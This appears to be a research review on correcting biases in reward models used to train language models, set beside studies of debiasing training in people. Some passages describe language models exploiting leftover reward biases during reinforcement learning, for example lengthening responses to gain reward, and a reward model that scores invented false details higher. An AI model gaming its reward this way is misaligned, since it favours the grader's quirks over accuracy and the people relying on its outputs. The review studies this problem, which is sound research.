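A survey of 30 published corrections recommends testing a corrected reward model by using it for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different language models. The developer then compares the outputs before and after the correction for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 corrections came with enough of this evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

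## Does a correction carry over to new tasks and survive further training?

Most corrections carry over to new prompts of the kind used to build them. Results are mixed for other domains and other biases. A language model trained on corrected scores can exploit any bias that remains. None of the studies discussed here fine-tuned a corrected reward model again to see whether its bias came back.

### From mathematics problems to other prompts

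Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems to find a length direction in each of five reward models, and deleted it. They then scored the responses in RewardBench 2, which also covers chat and safety. The table shows the correlation between score and length, pooled over all prompts.

| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.37 | 0.44 |
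| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The deletion nearly eliminated DeBERTa's preference for longer responses on prompts unlike the ones used to find the direction. But DeBERTa picked the best response only 26.4% of the time before the deletion and 24.2% after, and guessing would score about 25%. Because the model was already near chance, this test provides little evidence about whether the deletion harms its judgment of quality.

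The correlation rose in the other four models, although Fein and colleagues consider only the AllenAI model's rise significant. These models penalized padded mathematics answers, so deleting the direction raised the scores of long responses, which already scored higher than short ones on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues regard the rise as the expected result of undoing an overcorrection, but it could also mean that a correction suited to mathematics strengthens a preference for length elsewhere. A correlation pooled over prompts can't show which explanation is right, because some questions need longer answers than others.

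The direction for hedging carried over too. In 257 cases, deleting it changed which RewardBench 2 response a model preferred. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses 3.3 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty and the ones they replaced 2.4.

For open-ended chat, Fein and colleagues built a new length direction from chat responses instead of reusing the one from mathematics. They explain that the data used to find a direction matters in open-ended settings. They don't report how the mathematics direction would have done on the same chat test, so it's unknown how much reusing it would hurt performance.

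*BiasReducer* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment automatic. It learns one edit to a reward model's scoring weights for each feature, such as length or confidence. For each new dataset, it ranks the features by their influence on the scores and applies only the relevant edits. Across five reward models, it raised results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. These gains were larger than those from two methods that retrain the model.

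A bias may exist only on some prompts, which is one reason to choose edits separately for each dataset. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured how much adding a list to a response changed its score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On 512 varied prompts the average change was 0.02 points, so a developer who tested only those prompts would have found no bias to correct. On 64 requests for how-to guides the average change was 2.30 points, which gives the version with a list a 91% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula.

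### From targeted flaws to other flaws

HARVE edits a reward model to target only the few kinds of flaw it handles worst in professional answers, such as legal ones. Liu, Bo and colleagues also tested the edited models on flaws they had not targeted and on RM-Bench's Hard split. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Reward model | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench Hard |
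|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | +32.3 | +4.4 | +5.1 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | +20.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| GRM Llama 3B | +36.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3B | +17.3 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | +22.4 | +4.2 | +20.7 |
| FsfairX 8B | +29.5 | +0.9 | +3.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B, older | +18.5 | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | +15.2 | −1.9 | +1.1 |

HARVE's average gain was 24 points on the targeted flaws and 1 point on the others. Fine-tuning with five ordinary pairs for every corrective one did better on the untargeted flaws, raising accuracy for all eight models, by 2.2 points on average. The comparison favors fine-tuning, though, because its training pairs included every kind of professional flaw, while HARVE used only the targeted ones.

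Two groups of test pairs came from outside the professional material. On 226 pairs in which the worse answer addressed a slightly different question, HARVE raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points. On 193 pairs in which polished writing hid a flaw, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points, and the older Skywork model and the larger InternLM2 model each lost about 4.7 points. The edits carried over to only one of these two unfamiliar kinds of mistake, and a developer could not have predicted which from the method.

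The gains on RM-Bench are weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because the Hard split was also used in setting the strength of each edit. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't report the Easy split, where several other corrections lost accuracy. RM-Mistral, which accounts for almost half of the total gain, had the strongest edit of the eight, which may have made it penalize rich style instead of favoring it.

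Some models also lost points in particular subjects, which the averages don't show. GRM gained 33 points on chat but lost 7 on mathematics, and the smallest Skywork model gained 24 on chat but lost 7 on code. The smaller InternLM2 model gained 12 points on code but lost points on everything else.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-N selection is a more realistic test than a benchmark of fixed pairs, because the reward model has to choose among many responses to the same prompt. In Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 test on chat, the directions came from 293 prompts and the test responses came from 512 other prompts. The table shows the average correlation between score and length within each prompt, with Huang and colleagues' calibration for comparison.

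| Reward model | Uncorrected | Direction deleted | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 |

Deleting the direction moved every model's correlation with length closer to zero without reversing any of them. Calibration reversed the correlation in all three Skywork models, which came to favor shorter responses. On new mathematics problems, however, calibration left all five models favoring longer solutions. The AllenAI model's correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and the accuracy of the solutions it selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Deleting a direction found on other mathematics problems reduced the average correlation from 0.08 to below 0.01.

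This is good evidence that a length correction works on new prompts of the same kind, but not that it works on other kinds, because the chat directions were tested only on chat and the mathematics directions only on mathematics.

### Training a language model on corrected labels

Training a language model with a reward model gives it more opportunity to exploit a bias than selecting among its existing responses does, because training changes what the language model writes. Zhao and colleagues, whose method penalizes a reward model for following a fitted length curve, tested the corrected reward model in both selection and training. For DPO, they used it to relabel 8,000 existing preference pairs. The win rates below are adjusted for length and measured against the starting model.

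| Language model and use | Win rate, uncorrected → corrected | Average tokens, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of 8 | 68.3% → 72.6% | 148 → 125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 58.6% → 62.2% | 254 → 174 |
| Gemma2-9B, best of 8 | 62.9% → 66.7% | 179 → 123 |
| Gemma2-9B, DPO | 57.4% → 59.5% | 267 → 189 |

The correction helped in every case, and the DPO-trained models also did better on separate tests of conversation and instruction following. Zhao and colleagues didn't run PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because of its cost and sensitivity to settings. Their DPO training used a fixed set of responses, so they didn't run the hardest test, in which the language model gets scores for new responses it writes.

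Whether a correction seems to help can depend on the measure used. Shinoda and colleagues subtracted one point per thousand characters from the scores of the reward model GRM, then used the adjusted scores to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but the unadjusted rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2% as the average response shrank from 2,193 characters to 1,571. A score for multi-turn conversation also fell slightly, from 7.45 to 7.29 out of 10. The penalty probably removed some useful content along with the padding.

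Benchmark accuracy did not predict these results well. An uncorrected 70-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on both reward model benchmarks in the study, but Llama trained on its labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.6%, compared with 44.5% using the 2-billion-parameter GRM and the length penalty.

### What reinforcement learning does to a correction

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that a language model trained with reinforcement learning exploits whatever bias a correction leaves. The researchers reused a critic, a network that predicts how much reward a response will earn, to score mathematics solutions. The critic favored short responses, so they fitted a curve to its length bias and subtracted it. Four training runs differed only in how much of the curve the researchers subtracted.

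| Correction | Change in response length |
|---|---|
| None | −35.2% |
| Weaker | −4.2% |
| Stronger | +12.8% |
| Full | +33.6% |

Without a correction, the language model learned to shorten its responses. With the full correction, which was meant to make length irrelevant, it learned to lengthen them by almost the same proportion. The researchers conclude that the language model exploited the reward in both cases. The setting that would have kept length steady lies between those used in the two middle runs, and a developer could find it only by training.

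The fully corrected run also produced the paper's best result on a 2026 mathematics competition, 29.2%, compared with a peak of 25.0% for ordinary training on every correct label. The model therefore became more accurate even though it exploited length. However, the paper concludes from all four runs that rewarding the score directly "raises the ceiling and loses the policy", where the policy is the language model in training. Its alternative rewards a response only for clearing a threshold, so lengthening a passing response earns no extra reward.

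A language model corrected for one bias may also shift to another. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct less accurate on trivia, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. A measure of how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones also fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to score confident wording higher.

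Li and colleagues report a better outcome. They trained two Llama models with PPO for one pass through the data, using reward models corrected with their information penalty, and found no decline in the Llama models' reasoning or knowledge. This may be because the correction was mild at the setting they recommend.

A correction can also affect training by changing the size of the scores. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to

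e^(reward / β)

If β is 1, a two-point lead makes a response 7.4 times more likely relative to its rival than it was at the start. If a correction shrinks every score to a quarter, the same lead becomes half a point and the factor falls to 1.6. The reward model's rankings don't change, so an accuracy test won't detect the difference.

When Fein and colleagues deleted the hedging direction from one of the Skywork models, the average score gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 fell from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. A developer who trained with the edited model at the old value of β would see a much weaker effect and might blame the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after every correction.

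Few studies have checked whether a correction carries over to new tasks or survives further training. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections. For 12 of them, the studies reported that the language model's outputs improved but didn't track whether other biases grew. Another five made outputs worse in at least one setting, two of them in the survey's own retests. For the other 13, the studies didn't measure output quality. Nobody has yet tested the HARVE method in reinforcement learning either.

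### Does a removed bias come back?

Correcting a reward model by fine-tuning or editing changes its weights but not the training data, so a new model trained on that data will probably have the bias too. *Patterning in Practice* found the same style bias in a new Gemma model trained on the older Skywork data. Li and colleagues' standard reward model favored long responses, even though they describe its training data as having no explicit preference for length. This result is consistent with Moya and colleagues' theory.

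Clean preference data might not be enough either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to the language model a reward model is built on. Such a bias could reappear in every reward model built on the same base.

A developer can keep the data and methods used to correct a model. Corrective pairs can be used with any model, although the next model may correctly judge pairs that were chosen because an earlier one misjudged them. Patterning weights carried over within the Gemma family but barely helped Llama. A bias direction is specific to one model's internal representation, so it has to be recomputed for each new model, but this takes only a few hundred pairs.

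A developer may instead keep the corrected model and continue training it, for instance on a new batch of ordinary preference data. This is common, but its effect on a removed bias appears to be untested. Under the quadratic approximation used earlier for ties, each step of training on ordinary pairs closes a fixed fraction of the distance between the current length weight and the biased one. The bias would therefore return as fast as equally effective corrective steps had removed it.

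Mixing ties into the new data as corrective examples should limit how much of the bias returns. But as in any mixed training, the number of ties needed to hold the bias at a given level grows with the amount of ordinary data. A small set that was enough to correct the model when used alone might then be too small to keep it corrected.

Whether a correction lasts may also depend on its type. HARVE changes the scoring weights once, and further training can change them back. If a developer instead deletes the length direction from the hidden states every time the model scores a response, later changes to the weights along that direction have no effect. But training could still teach the network to encode length in a different direction. These are predictions, which a developer could easily test by correcting a reward model, fine-tuning it on ordinary pairs, and measuring its skew at intervals.

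### Biases that nobody has named

Correcting known biases leaves in place any that developers haven't noticed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy built an automatic five-step search for these, which needs only a reward model's scores and not its internals.

1. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt, along with their scores, and suggests features that the high-scoring responses share.
2. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible.
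3. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better. The search keeps features that raise the score but that Claude dislikes.
4. A language model suggests variations on the surviving features, and the cycle repeats.
5. Rewriting models from three companies create new pairs for the final tests, so that a result doesn't depend on one model's habits.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with invented prompts on 20 topics. It found 17 candidate preferences across seven of the topics, and 10 of them passed a final test on new prompts. The reward model still had these preferences after training on 26 million curated pairs.

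The strangest bias was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. Because one sampled response contained a typing error, the search tested spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40 points, and repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76. It then tested extra spacing, which raised the score by 0.91, and finally triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41. Claude preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs.

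A more serious bias concerned invented facts. The search found that, in answers about made-up events, the reward model favored short, unsourced quotations attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader problem and tested for it by adding plausible false details to the answers. This raised the score by 2.5 points on average, a lead that gives a response about a 93% chance of winning a comparison. Claude preferred the version with false details in 16% of pairs.

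Not all of the 10 are clearly errors. One is a preference for suggesting that a conspiracy believer see a mental health professional if the topic distresses them, which many people would consider good advice. The search uses Claude's judgment in place of human judgment, so it can find only disagreements between the reward model and Claude, and will miss any bias they share.

Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model's scores to estimate what else the search might miss. The first step often suggested the right feature even when the planted bias was weak compared with random variation in the scores. It did best when some of the sampled responses had the feature and others didn't, and it can't suggest a feature that none of them has. Each estimate comes from only ten trials.

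Nobody has yet tried to correct the biases that this search found, so it isn't known whether correcting them would take few examples, as with jargon, or be difficult, as with sycophancy. Some may never matter in practice. A language model that never writes triple spaces can't receive a reward for them, so training is unlikely to teach it to write them. A bias toward false details is more likely to cause problems, because language models already produce such details.

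## How quickly do people learn to correct a bias?

People can correct a general tendency, such as overconfidence, after one or two rounds of feedback, and more feedback of the same kind adds little. They are much slower to learn which of their individual judgments need correcting. Psychologists have had evidence of both for decades, but few of their studies varied the amount of training. Most compared one kind of training with another or with none, which shows whether training works but not how much people need.

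### Feedback on confidence

The best dose-response evidence comes from training in calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Most people are overconfident, so fewer than 70% of the answers they call 70% certain are right. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to correct this overconfidence with 11 training sessions. In each session, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions, stated the probability that each answer was right, and received detailed feedback on their calibration.

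Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, which covered 200 judgments. Another 2,000 judgments with further feedback added very little. A second experiment, with training shortened to three sessions, showed the same pattern. However, the two experiments trained only 24 people, and about a third of the participants had less to learn because they already used probabilities well on some tasks.

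Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people had learned a simple adjustment to the numbers they reported. Even untrained people are right more often when they feel more certain, so their mistake may lie in turning that feeling into a number. Someone who learns that only 75% of their "90% certain" answers are right can start saying 75% without knowing anything new about the questions. HARVE's edits to reward models' scoring weights worked in a similar way.

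People may need a second round of feedback when each round covers fewer judgments. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration and reduced their tendency to set probabilities too high. The improvement again came in a single step, this time between the second and third sessions.

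Sampling error could explain the delay. If a person is right about 70% of the time, their measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points over 200 questions and 6.2 points over 55. A typical overconfidence of about 6 points is therefore fairly clear over 200 questions but easy to miss over 55. Benson and Önkal's forecasters may have needed two rounds to see their own bias, although the experiment didn't test this.

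The form of the feedback matters as well as the amount. Benson and Önkal found that telling forecasters what had happened had very little effect. Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they rarely did. They performed worse than the equation and remained highly overconfident. In two experiments, neither the correct answers nor calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. In a third, an enhanced form of calibration feedback did, and people then relied more on the equation.

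### What the feedback left uncorrected

A fast improvement in average confidence can hide an error that hardly changes. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 new or long-forgotten questions to three groups. One group had no training, one had taken the calibration training months earlier, and the third was eight experts who had read the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. One type of question asked which of two cities had more people. They classed half the questions as easy because the two numbers being compared were far apart.

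| Group | Answers right | Average stated confidence | Typical calibration error | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (12 people) | 68% | 74% | 11 points | 0.37 |
| Trained with feedback (15) | 68% | 65% | 7 points | 0.30 |
| Experts (8) | 75% | 68% | 10 points | 0.60 |

The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Sensitivity is the rise in a person's confidence from hard to easy questions, divided by the rise in their accuracy. A perfectly sensitive person would score 1, and someone equally confident on hard and easy questions would score 0.

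All eight experts were underconfident. They knew from their reading that people tend to be overconfident, but they didn't know the size of their own error, and they seem to have lowered their confidence too far. Overall, they were about as badly calibrated as the untrained group. The people trained with feedback were the best calibrated, though ten of those 15 were also slightly underconfident.

The trained group was no better than the untrained group at telling easy questions from hard ones. Across all three groups, people got 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right, so their confidence should have been almost 24 points higher on the easy ones. A sensitivity of 0.30 implies a difference of only about 7 points. Most likely, training lowered everyone's probabilities by a similar amount, whatever the question.

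The benefit of training therefore depends on the difficulty of the test. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 78% right. The figure was 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts. The trained group was getting about 67% right by the end of training and got 68% right on this test, so the adjustment they had learned happened to suit it. On a much easier test, the same adjustment would have made them worse calibrated than people with no training.

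The experts' higher sensitivity is harder to explain. Nobody had tested them beforehand, so they might have acquired it through years of studying such judgments or always had it. They also knew more of the answers. Even so, they adjusted their confidence by only about 60% of the ideal amount, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that nobody had yet managed to improve this sensitivity through training.

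Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction for length had a similar limit, changing the reward models' general preference more than it improved their individual judgments.

### What a single session can do

Later training programs covered several biases at once. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, each covering three biases, in which people either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The videos defined the biases, showed examples and suggested ways to avoid them. In the first game, players made judgments while searching for a missing neighbor. After each of three levels, they received explanations, personal feedback on how biased they had been, and practice questions.

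Before and after training, participants answered different but equivalent questions, which the researchers scored from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all biased). The games immediately reduced the overall score by 46% in the first experiment and 32% in the second, and the videos by 19% and 26%. The next table shows the immediate improvement for each bias, in standard deviations.

| Bias | Game | Video |
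|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Blaming behavior on character instead of circumstances | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| Favoring evidence for what one already believes | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Relying too much on the first number considered | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Assuming that others think as one does | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype | 1.51 | 1.80 |

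As with reward models, the same method worked much better on some biases than on others. An hour of interactive training was no better than half an hour of video at reducing anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first number one sees.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from taking a similar test twice or from knowing what the researchers hoped to see. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because both groups took the same tests. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training, because the game was longer and also gave more feedback.

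A footnote contains a better test of whether the amount of training matters. In the first experiment, half of the players completed all three rounds of the game and half played only the first. Bias reduction did not differ significantly between the two groups. With about 80 players in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the full game, but the first round evidently produced much of the benefit. This fits the calibration results, although the biases and the training were quite different.

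Short training can also improve people's forecasts of real events. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events happen and to average several estimates (Mellers et al., 2014). The training took less than an hour, and over four years it improved forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the squared error of their probabilities, by 6 to 11% compared with no training. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

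Those tournaments compared people who received a whole package of lessons with people who received no training, so they can't show which lessons mattered or whether half the package would have been enough. The same is true of most short courses. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice followed 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging training in the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The researchers call their study exploratory, and the result comes from matching similar students after the fact.

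### Warning graders about their errors

Managers who rate employees are the closest human counterpart to AI graders. They usually score each person on several dimensions, such as leadership and analysis. Psychologists have long worried that managers tend to let one overall impression determine every score (halo) and to score everyone too high (leniency).

In rater-error training, raters learn about these errors, see examples and are told to avoid them. In *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, Latham, Wexley and Pursell randomly assigned 60 managers to a workshop, a group discussion or no training. Besides halo, the training covered first impressions, favoring people similar to oneself, and judging each candidate against the previous one. The managers later rated videotaped candidates.

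Training raters to make fewer rating errors does not necessarily make their ratings more accurate. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, showed raters short videotapes of actors whose scripts set how well they performed on each dimension, so the right scores were known. Training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, found the same in an experiment with 108 raters.

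Bernardin and Pence reported in 1980 that their training reduced both halo and leniency but made ratings less accurate. The usual explanation is that raters learned a new habit of giving lower scores and making them differ across dimensions.

Suppose an employee deserves 4 out of 5 for both leadership and analysis, and an untrained rater gives 5 for each. After a warning about halo and leniency, the rater gives 3 and 2. The new scores are lower and differ from each other, so by the usual measures both halo and leniency have shrunk. But the average distance from the right score has grown from 1 point to 1.5.

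The measures were flawed, as well as the training. Similar scores across dimensions and a high average can be correct, because people who are good at one part of a job are often good at others, and some groups of employees do perform well. Treating these patterns as errors is like assuming that an unbiased reward model must have a skew of 50%. It also rewards overcorrection, because a rater who gives everyone low and scattered scores will look free of both errors.

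The experimental setting may have made this worse. The purpose of error training is obvious to participants, so they could have changed their scores to match what they thought the researchers wanted. That would explain why the measures of error changed so readily while accuracy did not improve.

### Teaching a shared standard

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative called frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters what good and bad performance look like and includes little about errors. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version, which takes about 45 minutes.

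1. The trainer reads out the definition of each dimension and its rating scale.
2. The trainer describes behavior that would earn a high, middling or low score on each scale.
3. Participants watch a practice video of someone who does well on some dimensions and badly on others, then rate that person.
4. The group compares its ratings, and the trainer explains which score the person should have received on each dimension and why.

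The practice video is useful because the person in it performs well on some dimensions and poorly on others. A rater who gives the same score on every dimension will get some of them wrong, and so will one who lowers every score. The feedback can correct both errors without mentioning either. Because the video exposes both, it resembles a two-sided test for overcorrection in a reward model.

Gorman and colleagues combined data on 471 students from four earlier studies. The students rated two executives on five dimensions after a 45-minute session. For 302 of them, the session was frame-of-reference training, while the other 169 went over the definitions and watched a general video about assessing performance. Frame-of-reference training helped most in recognizing poor performance, and its effect differed little between universities. Because both sessions were equally long, session length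 alone can't explain the benefit.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments, also found frame-of-reference training effective. It compared four kinds of training by their effects on halo, leniency, and the accuracy of ratings and observation. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

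Roch and colleagues also found that one of the training's largest gains was in differential accuracy, which measures whether a rater puts the right people ahead of others on each dimension. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount can't improve that measure, so raters had learned something about individual performances, whereas the calibration training seems mainly to have taught people a general adjustment.

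However, accuracy in these studies means agreement with experts. In the four studies that Gorman and colleagues combined, three experienced assessors rated each video separately and then agreed on the target scores. Experts don't always agree, and researchers define the right score in different ways. A trained rater may also have learned the trainers' preferences.

Adding a warning to this training can make it less effective. Pulakos tested error training and accuracy training separately and together. Accuracy training worked alone, but less well when combined with error training. One plausible reason is that the two lessons conflict when an employee is good on every dimension, because raters have just heard that giving similar scores is a mistake.

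The training also has to suit the task. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports that raters agreed with each other more when their training matched the type of rating form they used.

None of this shows how long the training needs to be. Gorman and colleagues write that no research had meaningfully compared different durations. The 45-minute session is therefore a convention, and a shorter one might work as well.

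### What warnings, feedback and practice teach

A warning can teach people which way they tend to err without changing their judgments. Morewedge and colleagues tested how well participants could recognize and name the biases, and how often they committed them. In the first experiment, the video raised the recognition score from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the game raised it only from 36 to 59. But the game, which taught players more about their own answers, reduced the biases themselves by more than twice as much as the video did.

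Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, separated these factors further in an online experiment. They randomly assigned 3,667 British adults to 18 conditions and asked them five questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. The table shows the average number of right answers in some of the conditions, calculated from the published score distributions.

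| Condition | Right answers out of five |
|---|---|
| No training | 2.24 |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.26 |
| Instruction to think carefully, with a 20-second wait | 2.29 |
| Payment of 20 pence per right answer | 2.53 |
| Short training | 2.75 |
| Long training | 3.17 |

Telling people to reason, or making them wait, had no detectable effect. Paying them helped slightly, so a lack of effort explains only a little of the error. Both kinds of training helped more than payment. Participants answered three practice questions, each built around a different bias, and learned the correct answers. None of these questions appeared in the test.

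The long version added an explanation of each bias and asked participants to write four sentences about what they had learned. Judging by the median completion times, the short training took about a minute and a half and the long one about five minutes. The long version thus took more than three times as long and produced a little less than twice the gain. The difference in gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two versions also differed in content, so three more practice questions might have helped more or less than the explanations did.

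Practice seems to help most when people find out what they got wrong. In rater training, repeated practice ratings improve accuracy, and feedback on those ratings increases the effect. Teaching raters the standard makes them agree more closely, but it may add little accuracy beyond what practice and feedback provide. If so, much of the benefit of frame-of-reference training might come from the practice video and the discussion after it, which take up only part of the 45 minutes.

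## Do the gains in people last, and do they carry over?

Training can reduce a bias for two or three months, at least on tests similar to those used in the training. There is far less evidence that it improves decisions in other settings, where nobody mentions bias. One field experiment found such an improvement, but most of the trained participants still made the wrong choice.

People who do badly on a test some weeks after training may have forgotten what they learned, or they may remember it but not see that it applies to the problem. A good result can also be misleading, because the test may resemble the training so closely that people only have to recognize a familiar kind of question.

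### How few studies looked

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched four databases for studies that tried to reduce a specific cognitive bias and either measured that bias at least two weeks after training or tested for transfer. Transfer meant that people behaved differently in a realistic situation outside the training, without knowing that anyone was measuring their bias, so new questions of the same type did not count.

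Only 12 of 52 articles qualified. Of the rest, 29 didn't properly test a way of reducing cognitive bias, six tested only whether training helped on similar questions, and five didn't measure whether gains lasted or carried over. The 12 articles described 17 experiments, all of which measured whether gains lasted, but only one measured whether they carried over. Eleven of the 12 articles tested games, videos or slideshows meant to reduce the same six biases, which matter in intelligence analysis.

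Most of these studies found that the training still had an effect at follow-up, up to 12 weeks later, and that games worked better than videos. Even so, Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life. They suspect that people often learn a trick for one kind of task without changing how they think in general. But with only one qualifying study, the review mainly shows that researchers had hardly tested transfer, not that it fails.

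### Two and three months later

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared a game with a video and retested people online eight weeks after the first experiment and 12 weeks after the second. At the follow-ups, people who had played the game still scored 35% and 24% lower on overall bias, respectively, than before training, and about three quarters of the immediate effect remained. People who had watched the video scored 20% and 19% lower. The video's effect held steady in the first experiment and shrank by about a quarter in the second.

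The averages hide large differences between biases. The table shows the improvement for each bias, in standard deviations, immediately after training and at the follow-up. The first three biases come from the eight-week experiment and the others from the 12-week one.

| Bias | Game, immediate → later | Video, immediate → later |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
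| Blaming behavior on character instead of circumstances | 1.12 → 0.72 | 0.38 → 0.52 |
| Favoring evidence for what one already believes | 1.09 → 0.58 | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| Relying too much on the first number considered | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.66 |
| Assuming that others think as one does | 1.11 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.14 |
| Judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype | 1.51 → 1.05 | 1.80 → 1.09 |

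The game's effect on two of the biases roughly halved, while its effect on people's view of their own bias hardly changed. Korteling and colleagues dismiss the results on anchoring (being swayed by a first number) because answers to different questions in that test agreed poorly. Poor agreement usually makes a real effect harder to detect rather than producing a false one, but it also makes it unclear what the test measured.

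People forgot the content of the lessons faster than they lost the benefit, so forgetting what a bias is called evidently doesn't bring the whole bias back. Eight weeks after the first experiment, only about half of the game's improvement in recognizing the biases remained, and a little less than half of the video's.

Morewedge and colleagues also tested for a limited kind of transfer. Their game taught three forms of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, and their test covered those three and three others. Right after the game, people had improved by 0.78 standard deviations on the forms it taught and by 0.79 on the others. Eight weeks later, the gains were 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the others.

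They interpret the gains on untaught forms as a sign that the training generalized. But it would be odd for a skill to last longer on untaught problems than on those the game covered. After adjustment for starting scores, the two sets of problems didn't differ significantly at the follow-up, so the contrast may be due to chance. People may also have improved by taking the tests three times, and the experiment had no untrained group to check for this.

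Another study in the review, by Rhodes and colleagues, did include a group that watched an unrelated video. These people were less biased eight weeks later than right after the video, so taking the tests must itself reduce measured bias. The games reduced it more. Some of the lasting improvement in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments therefore probably came from practice at the test, but probably not all of it.

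### Does more training last longer?

Several studies in the review varied how much people trained. Their results suggest that testing people right after training can give a wrong estimate of how much a second session helps.

In one study by Clegg and colleagues, people who played a game twice, seven to ten days apart, showed no less bias immediately afterwards than people who played it once. After eight weeks, they showed less confirmation bias, but no less of the other two biases. In a second study with different biases, the advantage of playing twice again appeared only at the 12-week follow-up.

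Bessarabova and colleagues found the reverse for people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others. In two of their three experiments, a second session helped immediately, but eight weeks later people who had played once did just as well as those who had played twice. Playing for 60 minutes instead of 30 made no difference in any of the three experiments, each of which had more than 600 participants.

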